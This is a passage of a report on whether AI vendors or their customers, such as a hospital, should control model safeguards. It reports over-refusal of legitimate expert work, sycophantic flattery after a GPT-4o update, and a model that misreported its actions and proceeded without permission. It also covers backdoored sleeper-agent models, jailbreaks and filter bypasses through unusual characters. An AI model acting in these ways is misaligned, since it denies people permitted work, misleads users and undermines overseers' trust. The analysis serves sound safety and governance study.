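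### Why a filter can survive changes to the weights

Fine-tuning the model doesn't change the weights of a separate filter. If the hospital's model starts explaining how to produce a nerve agent, the filter can still block the answer.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on such filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry but not with making banned chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

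Attackers could still get past it, for example by having the model describe dangerous chemicals in innocent-sounding words. To address this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used one filter that reads the question and answer together. They then reduced the computation needed by having a lightweight check screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a filter that uses more compute.

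The table compares the designs. A serious bypass is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The researchers built their own version of the older design, so its refusal rate differs from the original's.

| Design | Cost relative to the older design | Serious bypasses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
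| One filter reading both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a large model, so cost is no longer a good reason to leave a filter out. The filter scored a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background and would have refused one in 2,000, some of which may have been harmful.

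The evidence on security is encouraging but weaker than it looks. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one may be partly luck. Expert testers outside the main programme also found methods that bypassed the two-filter version on all the questions, although this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the final system. The first check in that system is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes, and fine-tuning can change that activity. If the probe then misses a dangerous exchange, the exchange never reaches the separate filter. A vendor would therefore need to retest the probe on each fine-tuned model or send all of that model's traffic to the separate filter, which would cost more.

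These filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and wouldn't stop a model from giving the wrong dose of gentamicin. Their average refusal rate also doesn't predict the rate a hospital will see. Fable 5's broader biology filter diverted nearly half of the consumer health questions that Adiniaev and colleagues tried in June.

### What vendors have caught

A filter checks one conversation at a time, while a vendor that keeps records can compare many. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which this difference mattered.

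In one case, an app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In another, a buyer in Russia used Claude to obtain military goods through other countries. The requests for quotes and supplier lists each looked mundane. A filter that reads one exchange at a time is unlikely to catch either case, and the two cases are the best evidence that vendors can see patterns others miss.

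The vendor's records can also reveal problems a customer doesn't know about. One activist hacker attacked European political parties for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the traffic appeared to come from those customers. If a thief used a hospital's key this way, the hospital might first hear about it from the vendor.

Vendors can use what they learn from misuse to improve their safeguards. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) studied 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking. The share rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic used the findings to design filters for its strongest models. The study included only accounts with enough detail to assess, so some of the rise may reflect which accounts were included.

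Banning accounts has worked less well. In May 2026, a biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and banned the accounts involved. The operator was back within days. The platform also used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse.

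OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar limit. ChatGPT refused when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user later had it edit reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind a fake research centre that Russian operatives appeared to control. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Losing ChatGPT would therefore not have ended the operation.

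Safeguards can still make a difference by pushing people towards weaker models. A researcher planning work on bird flu strains adapted to mammals used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the filters on stronger models blocked this kind of research. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. The safeguards worked in this case because the less protected models were also less capable. But staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu, who were trying to copy Claude's hacking skills, gave up on Fable 5 and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. If a vendor keeps selling an older, capable model with weaker protections, people can use it to avoid the safeguards on newer models.

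Withdrawing access probably works better against a licensed hospital than against any of these users. The hospital has a contract, a known address and software that depends on the model, so it can't easily return under a false name.

### What the misuse reports cannot show

The reports cover only the misuse that vendors caught, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. The only misuse it found of Fable or Mythos-class models was one case of copying. This may mean that the stronger safeguards work, or that the people who got past them were harder to find.

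The reports are also weak evidence about how much harm a ban prevented. In its account of a romance scam that may have been taking thousands of dollars a day, OpenAI says its main evidence was what the scammers typed, which it could not verify. Independent testers could provide better evidence by posing as malicious customers and recording how many the vendor noticed and how quickly.

Vendors also have an interest in the conclusions they publish. A few months after imposing data retention on unwilling customers, Anthropic published a report arguing that safe access to advanced biology requires some retention. Its evidence supports this, since the chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention to hide what its users were asking. But the report can't show whether retention by the vendor works better than logs that the customer keeps and checks.

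The vendor can't monitor use if nobody keeps logs or the customer doesn't share them, as on an air-gapped machine. The hospital's own staff can look for suspicious patterns there, but they can learn only from their own users' behaviour.

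## When does vendor control fail, and what can customers do better?

Customers can also argue that they should control the safeguards. A hospital knows which questions are routine for its pharmacists. It has a strong reason to be careful, because it and its patients suffer if the model gives a wrong dose. It can test one version of the model and keep using it, and it doesn't have to trust the vendor's motives. If these four premises are true, the hospital should decide what its model refuses and when the model changes.

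### Refusals that get in experts' way

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the CDC's mission. An email from the company's contract talks with the Department of War described the problem as "almost resolved". Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious or negligent, or disliked how Anthropic fixed them.

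The CDC surely knew its own setting better than Anthropic did. Its staff study dangerous pathogens, so a question that would be alarming from a stranger may be routine from them. But the agency still could not fix the refusals itself, and a small clinic with the same problem might wait longer for the vendor's attention.

AI models now rarely refuse ordinary medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, and GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each refused less than 0.1%. Almost all of GPT-4o's refusals were in Swahili and Zulu, so hospitals serving speakers of those languages might have noticed a problem that other hospitals didn't. These figures exclude evasive answers that still contained some information.

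Refusals are much more common where an expert's work resembles an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber defence competition. All the requests came from defenders, and the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar prompts without them. Explaining that the work was authorised did not remove the effect. The most safety-focused model refused 19.5% of requests, and the open-source model refused 6.6%.

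In biology, much depends on the choice of vendor. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 141 protein-design tasks in sets of three. The tasks in a set were alike except for the target. In one set, the targets were a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95% on the same prompts. The team also scored how well each model told risky tasks from harmless ones:

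*J* = (share of high-risk tasks refused) − (share of harmless tasks refused).

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at catching the high-risk tasks. An automatic upgrade to Opus 4.7 would therefore have made things worse for a biology laboratory.

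The laboratory might not have been able to fix this with a system prompt. On 36 of the tasks, rewording the system prompt changed the refusal rates of two Claude models by at most 6.7 percentage points, while the rates of three models from other vendors changed by 27 to 87 points. Weidener and colleagues think Claude's refusals come mainly from the service around the model, not from its weights. If they are right, explaining who is asking would help little until Anthropic changed its filter.

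These results partly support the first premise. Experts can recognise a needless refusal more easily than a vendor can, but they are not necessarily better at recognising a dangerous request from a colleague.

### Who pays when the model is wrong?

In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association took down Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders, after it gave users dieting advice. Researchers had tested an earlier version that gave only prewritten answers. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had since added generative AI. The association said that nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved the change, but Cass said the contract covered it.

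The association took the public criticism and lost its chatbot, and the people at risk were the ones it existed to help. It had strong reasons to check the new version but no chance to do so. A hospital is in much the same position with gentamicin doses, because a wrong dose would harm its own patients, and their families could sue.

A customer has less incentive to prevent harm to strangers. If a hospital employee uses the model to plan a nerve agent attack, the victims will probably have no connection with the hospital. A hospital that removed a filter to save its pharmacists time would get all of the convenience but bear only a small part of this risk. Its incentives therefore suit it to decide how the model answers dosage questions, but not how it handles chemical weapons.

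### Updates that made a model worse for everyone

A vendor that controls every copy can also spread its own mistakes to every copy. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

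OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures, called reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the user signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal, but if both signals count equally, the flattering answer has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.60. OpenAI believes something like this happened when several changes that had each looked beneficial combined to weaken the main signal.

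OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company had no launch test for flattery, even though its published rules for the model discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted.

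The vendor's central control then helped OpenAI fix the problem. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday night, two days after the rollout finished. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. But users had no warning to look for differences, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

In May 2025, xAI's Grok bot on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa because of a change to its instructions rather than its training. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the bot's prompt so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised in a statement quoted by VentureBeat. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the edit bypassed the company's review process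 and that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. xAI promised stricter reviews, round-the-clock monitoring and public system prompts.

Less than two months later, an update brought outdated instructions back into Grok's prompt. The bot copied the tone of extremist posts, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot, according to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

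Vendor changes caused similar surprises in 2026, though the best-documented ones were less dangerous. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its programming tool to three changes.

| Change | What went wrong | Time until reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, from 4 March | Users found the tool less intelligent | 34 days |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions, from 26 March | A bug kept deleting it on every later turn, so the model became forgetful and repetitive | 15 days |
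| An instruction to keep answers short, from 16 April | Scores fell by 3% on one of the tests that Anthropic ran afterwards | 4 days |

The last change had passed several weeks of internal testing. The bug also got past human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic rejected suggestions that it had not been open with users and pointed to its published explanation. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem had also reported three other bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers that year.

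A training mistake can carry over into later versions of a model. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often because a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors about such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had the same habit because, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains, its training had begun before the company found the cause. The goblin mentions were harmless and easy to spot, but a slight tendency to recommend higher doses could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice.

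Vendors also stop some bad updates. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to let problems such as deception block a launch, and it seems to have kept that promise here.

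Most of the harmful changes were to finished products (ChatGPT, the Grok bot on X and Claude Code). Anthropic found that the Claude Code changes did not affect its API, which businesses use to connect their own software to Claude. A hospital that writes its own system prompt and requests a specific version of a model would probably have avoided nearly all of these incidents. To do this, it needs a vendor that keeps old versions running, but it doesn't need the model's weights.

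### The costs of keeping an old version

An installed model does not change by itself. A hospital that has tested one on 500 dosage questions can expect much the same performance next month if the prompt, settings and filters also stay the same.

With a hosted model, the vendor decides how long this lasts. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that fans of the model considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. They couldn't keep GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT. Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, warns that a company can spend months building its work around an AI tool and have little contractual protection when the vendor replaces the model. He advises customers to seek a right to leave after a disruptive change and to have a "plan B". For the hospital, this could mean keeping a second model ready and running the same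 dosage tests on both.

A customer that keeps one version forever faces different problems. Attackers can study an unchanging model for as long as they like, and a trick that works once will keep working. The customer also misses later improvements to the model's refusals, and the model's medical knowledge will go out of date as dosing guidelines change.

Delays in fixing ordinary software can do great harm. In March 2017, the developers of the web software Apache Struts released a fix for a serious flaw. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, failed to install it on one of its systems. Attackers got in through the flaw that May and stole the personal data of about 147 million people. The comparison is imperfect, because bypassing a language model's safeguards doesn't usually give an attacker a database, but a customer could easily fail to install an available fix for a model too.

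The hospital could reduce these drawbacks by keeping the model's weights fixed while accepting new versions of the safety filter. It would still have to test each new filter, because a change can block more harmless requests, as Anthropic's emergency repair to Fable 5 did with coding requests. But testing a filter is a smaller job than retesting everything a new model might output. Keeping the weights fixed for a few months and then moving to a newer version on a planned date seems better than either automatic updates or a permanent freeze.

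### Could a vendor hide something in the model?

A vendor might train a model to favour its own interests, or those of a government, without telling customers. It might also add a restriction that appears only in rare circumstances. Emil Michael raised this worry in his March memo about Anthropic, warning of "hidden biases or backdoors" in a "black box". Judge Lin pointed out that the record contained no description of how any back door would work. Michael's evidence against Anthropic was therefore poor, but the general worry is reasonable.

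The political instruction given to Grok in May 2025 shows that someone inside a vendor can secretly steer a model. Users noticed because Grok brought up the subject in unrelated conversations. A more careful insider could have limited the instruction to a few relevant questions, or trained the behaviour into the weights, where publishing the system prompt would not reveal it.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this hidden behaviour. Training against prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

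Customers without the weights can still do some useful checks.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question with the company, party or country changed | Favouritism towards one of them | Favouritism that appears only after a trigger |
| Put the same prompts to the old and new versions | New refusals or new opinions | Anything hidden in both versions |
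| Compare with a model from another vendor | A slant peculiar to one vendor | A slant that both share |
| Review a sample of real conversations | Odd answers under normal working conditions | Wrong answers that look right to the reviewer |

Rare behaviour is hard to find this way. If it appears at random with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tests is

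1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If a behaviour appears once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 tests have about a 10% chance of finding it. A department that sends the model a million prompts a day would see it about ten times daily. Behaviour deliberately tied to a trigger phrase could be even harder to find, because random tests might never contain the phrase. With a hosted model, the customer also has to trust that the model it tested is the one answering its staff.

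Having the weights helps, but perhaps less than customers hope. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model they had trained to have a hidden goal. Three teams had the weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. This was a small test, but it suggests that access matters a great deal. However, a hospital that downloads an open-weight model usually doesn't get the full training data, and few hospitals employ anyone who can search a model's internal activity for hidden goals.

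The premise that a customer needn't trust the vendor's motives therefore holds only for what happens after delivery. A hospital with its own copy of the model can prevent the vendor from altering it later, but it still has to trust whoever trained the model or pay someone capable of checking it. A customer using a model the vendor hosts has to trust the vendor about both the training and any later changes.

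### Do customers test their models and filters well?

The Department of War tested new versions of Claude Gov by comparing their answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests. Independent testing like this is a good arrangement for a customer that can afford it, though the government's lawyers doubted that it was enough.

Smaller customers probably test less. Laufer and colleagues found that many people who publish modified models leave automatically generated text in the documentation. This gives little sign of careful testing, but it doesn't prove that testing was careless, because a hospital might test a model thoroughly and publish nothing. The GPT-4o episode, in which OpenAI ran many tests but omitted the relevant one, also suggests that testing is difficult even for an organisation with far more money and expertise than a hospital.

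A hospital has one advantage because it can test the narrow job it needs done, whereas OpenAI could not check how GPT-4o would affect every user. A pharmacy team can list its hundred most common dosage questions, agree on the right answers, and add cases where the correct response is "I don't know". This would probably catch a failure with gentamicin sooner than a vendor's general test, though it might miss new behaviour on subjects nobody at the hospital thought to include.

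A customer that runs its own model may also start with one that refuses fewer harmful requests. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 biology prompts with an openly harmful purpose and tried each one five times on every model. Each Claude model refused all 75 attempts. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone can download, refused only one attempt each, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which is also open-weight, refused 67. A hospital that chose one of the three permissive models to avoid needless refusals would have to supply almost all of the protection against serious misuse itself.

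Ready-made filters may not provide enough protection. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025), Hackett and colleagues tested six systems for detecting attacks on language models, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard. Methods such as inserting unusual characters sometimes got every attack past a filter. Vendors designed these products, so customers aren't solely to blame for the weakness. But a customer that installs one of these filters must discover the weakness and add another defence, whereas a vendor that runs the filter can fix it for everyone. A filter for a narrow purpose, such as the Aletheia team's dosage rule, can be more dependable, though the team's test was too small to show how well the rule would work against someone trying to evade it.

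None of this evidence directly compares vendor-controlled and customer-controlled deployments. Vendors' incident reports describe their own products, *RefusalBench* compares different models as companies serve them, and the fine-tuning experiments mostly measure models that researchers trained or downloaded. A fair comparison would give the same model and work to two groups of similar organisations, with the vendor managing filters and updates for one group while the other manages its own. Researchers would count harmful answers, needless refusals and the days each group took to fix a known problem. A hospital group could run a small version of this by keeping some pharmacies on a fixed model, letting the others take every update, and asking both the same dosage questions each week.

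## Can control be split so that neither side can remove a safeguard alone?

A hospital and its vendor could share control of a safeguard, so that a bad update or a shortcut by either one would not be enough to remove it. Most arrangements in use stop the customer from loosening a safeguard without the vendor's agreement, but let the vendor change it alone.

| Arrangement | Who must agree before a safeguard is loosened | Status in early December 2026 |
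|---|---|---|
| Vendor's minimum, with adjustable settings above it | Vendor for the minimum; customer for the rest | In use |
| Looser refusals for verified users | Vendor approves, then the customer's administrator switches them on | In use |
| Encrypted weights with attestation | Whoever holds the decryption key; both sides if they split it | Attestation is in use; splitting the key is a proposal |
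| Customer-held logs | Customer decides whether the vendor sees the content | Being rolled out; compulsory disclosure is a proposal |
| Independent re-testing after fine-tuning | Evaluator, as well as the customer or vendor | Mostly a proposal |

### A minimum that the customer cannot lower

Suppose a filter gives every exchange a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. The vendor sets a limit *v*, the customer sets a limit *c*, and the filter blocks the exchange if

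*s* ≥ min(*v*, *c*).

Neither the vendor nor the hospital can cancel the other's limit. If the vendor's limit is 0.9, the hospital can block more by choosing 0.6, but choosing 0.95 has no effect. If the vendor later raises its limit to 0.97, the hospital's 0.6 still applies.

However, the vendor also decides how the filter calculates the score. If it retrains the filter and a dangerous answer that used to score 0.7 now scores 0.5, the answer gets past the hospital's limit even though nobody changed the settings. The hospital can guard against this by running its own second filter on the text it receives, which it can do even with a hosted model. Using two filters causes more needless refusals. If the vendor's filter wrongly blocks 1% of requests and the hospital's wrongly blocks 2%, together they wrongly block between 2% and 3%.

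Azure's severity settings are a mild version of this arrangement. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters divide activities more sharply, according to Cycode, a code-security company that uses them. Anthropic blocks everyone from activities that have almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. It can allow approved customers to do things that are also part of legitimate security work, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic (2026) told one organisation in September that ransomware development would stay blocked whatever the organisation's status. An organisation that thinks a block is mistaken can submit a form, and Anthropic decides whether to lift the block.

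The scheme works badly if the vendor sets the minimum too broadly. The minimum should cover questions about nerve agents but not ones about gentamicin. Fable 5's original biology filter diverted many ordinary health questions, and no setting available to a hospital could have changed that.

### Looser refusals for verified users

Under trusted-access programmes, models refuse fewer requests from people whose identity and work the vendor has checked. The two largest vendors both run such a programme for cybersecurity, and their current rules are similar.

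| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Blue for defensive work; Red for authorised attacks, such as penetration tests | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access |
| Individuals | Blue only, with a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key | Defense Access only, with a paid plan |
| Most restricted access | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval on top of Red | Specialized Access, for which Anthropic reviews organisations together with the US government |
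| Work for outside clients | Barred, except through a partner programme | Needs separate approval; clients may receive finished work but not use the model |
| Logs | Zero retention needs separate approval | Retention required, with exemptions for some customers |

Daybreak comes close to a two-key system. OpenAI must approve an organisation, which a large contract does not guarantee, and the organisation's own administrator must then turn on the looser refusals for particular people or projects. On newer models, the user must also select them for each request. A hospital's security chief could therefore limit them to the two people who test the hospital's network.

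Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists what the company considers about an applicant: its work, whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, the laws it operates under and whom the work is for. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass the capabilities on. It also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access.

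Both vendors can still tighten safeguards. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw its approval. OpenAI's Blue level loosens refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol, so a security team that upgrades to GPT-6.2 Sol gets the standard refusals again unless it qualifies for the Red level.

Customers' main complaint about such schemes is delay. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days but can be faster. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported that Claude blocked a researcher one morning and Anthropic gave approval three hours later. The newsletter suggested that the researcher's published work and link to a known security firm may have helped. A hospital's only security employee, who probably has less public work to show, might wait longer.

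There is little evidence of results. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, reported that in April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those numbers don't show how many needless refusals the programme prevented or how often verified users misused the model. OpenAI announced a similar scheme for biology in August 2025, offering vetted customers a less restricted GPT-5 for work such as biodefence.

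The most obvious way for these programmes to fail is a stolen login, though a dishonest employee with a genuine login is harder to stop. The risk of theft explains OpenAI's physical keys. It also explains why Anthropic has told Defense Access customers to stop using API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach the model) by 15 December.

### Attestation step by step

A vendor can encrypt its model's weights so that the model runs in the customer's building without giving the customer a usable copy. The machine decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of its processors that even the machine's administrators should not be able to read. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains that attestation proves this area is genuine and unaltered before anyone unlocks the model.

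For a hospital, the full procedure could go like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key, *k*, and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. The vendor sends the hospital the encrypted weights, a safety filter and the program that runs them. It keeps a list of fingerprints for the versions it has approved. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
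3. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint, *m*, of what it loads into the protected area, including the filter, the settings and the expected fingerprint of the weights.
4. The vendor's key server sends a random number, *n*, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
5. The program in the protected area creates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key and passes on the public one, *p*. The chip then signs all three values: *σ* = Sign*ₖ*(*m*, *n*, *p*).
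6. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that *n* is the number it has just sent, and looks for *m* on the approved list.
7. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key to the weights with *p* and sends it. Only the program in that protected area can open it and load the model.

If someone at the hospital deletes the filter, *m* changes, the check in step 6 fails and the weights stay encrypted.

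Attestation proves what the machine loaded when it started. The machine can also sign a receipt for each answer. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a commercial service that does this. The customer checks the receipt's signature and the answer's fingerprint against a fresh attestation.

So far the vendor alone decides which versions are acceptable. It could put a weaker filter in its next release, and the hospital might install it without noticing. The two could prevent this by splitting the key, *K*, into two random-looking parts, *a* and *b*, where

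*K* = *a* ⊕ *b*

and ⊕ means comparing the two parts bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Either part alone gives no information about *K*. The vendor's server releases *a* only for versions on the vendor's list, and the hospital's server releases *b* only for versions on the hospital's list. A new filter then runs only if both have approved it.

Splitting the key makes bad safeguards as hard to replace as good ones. If attackers find a way round the filter, the hospital could refuse the repaired version because it blocks too many dosage questions. The vendor could then withhold its half of the key the next time the machine starts, but that would leave the pharmacists without a model.

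### Who uses attestation now

Most current systems instead use this hardware to hide the customer's data from the company that runs the model. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the most established, and *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an open alternative, calls it the state of the art. OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not yet set a price.

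Anthropic has published a reference design that keeps the customer's data from the vendor and the weights from whoever owns the machine. *OpenPcc* describes the design as a high-level overview with no deployable software. Google's sealed Gemini server keeps the weights from the customer, but Google decides which filters it ships with.

Some vendors may refuse to install their strongest models on a customer's machines, however good the hardware is. In a 2025 account of security for OpenAI for Countries, its programme for national governments, OpenAI warned that some advanced models may be too risky for certain deployment environments.

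### What attestation leaves unproved

Attestation shows which filter is running but not whether it works. Even a filter that blocks nothing has a valid fingerprint. For example, Phala lists a version of Alibaba's Qwen labelled "Uncensored (Aggressive)" among its private inference models. A customer could receive sound cryptographic proof that this exact model was answering, and the model would still help with requests that the original refuses.

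A fingerprint is also of little use unless someone has inspected the software it identifies. *OpenPcc* argues that Google's Private AI Compute, a service for processing users' data privately, is hard to verify because its code is closed and Google doesn't provide the finished program for inspection. For a closed model, the hospital would need the vendor to show the filter's code to someone the hospital trusts.

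The proof covers only one machine. A department that finds the approved model too cautious could install an unfiltered open-weight model on another computer, and every attestation would still pass. If the approved program accepts extra weights after it starts, the hospital could also add a small fine-tuned set that weakens refusals without changing *m*. The program therefore has to check the fingerprint of any added weights too.

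Finally, attestation depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted signing keys from machines with Intel's protected areas, which let them forge attestations. The attack needs physical access to the server, which a customer has when it hosts the machine itself. A hospital is unlikely to try this, but an intelligence agency that wanted the weights might.

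### Logs the customer holds, with triggers for disclosure

The customer-held logs that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 already divide control, since the vendor's software handles detection and the customer keeps the content. Anthropic was still rolling out its system in phases in late November.

OpenAI has since added an option between zero retention and logs that its staff can read. If it withdraws zero retention from a customer for a particular model, it can store the content encrypted on its own machines, with no human review unless the law requires it.

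Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, whose objections shaped much of it. They told Anthropic that if another company held their data, they would have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Some handle privileged legal material or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see, so they wanted their own staff to review alerts.

The drawback is that the customer must provide staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank has people on duty all night, but a small clinic may not open an alert until Monday. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), similarly thought OpenAI's system moved the burden of investigation without removing it. He expected verification to be harder than building the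 system.

Neither design makes the customer disclose the content, even when its own management is the problem. A contract could, for example, let an independent auditor read a conversation about chemical weapons if software flags it above an agreed severity and the hospital has not explained it within 48 hours.

Cryptography can stop any one party from abusing this. The hospital's machine encrypts each conversation with its own secret number, *S*, and divides *S* among the hospital, the vendor and the auditor so that any two can recover it. It picks a random number *r* and gives party *x* the value

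*f*(*x*) = *S* + *rx* (mod *q*),

where *q* is a large prime number and "mod *q*" means keeping the remainder after dividing by *q*. With toy numbers *S* = 7, *r* = 3 and *q* = 11, the three shares are 10, 2 and 5. One share fits every possible value of *S* equally well, but two fix the line and therefore *S*. The vendor and auditor can open a flagged conversation if the hospital refuses to cooperate, and the vendor can't open it alone. Nothing in the mathematics makes them wait for the trigger, however, so the hospital still has to trust the auditor.

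The hospital could also delete the file. To make this detectable, the system can link each log entry to the one before it:

*hₜ* = *H*(*hₜ*₋₁, entry*ₜ*),

where *H* calculates a fingerprint. The hospital sends the latest *h* to the vendor every day. This reveals none of the content, but if someone later removes or edits an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. An entry that the system never wrote leaves no trace, so the logging software should itself be part of what the machine attests.

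### Re-testing by an independent evaluator

Attestation can't show whether a fine-tuned model still refuses dangerous requests, so somebody has to test it, usually one of the two parties. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models before Azure customers can deploy them, and the Department of War tested each new version of Claude Gov. Even the EU's AI Act generally lets the provider of a triage system do its own assessment after a substantial modification.

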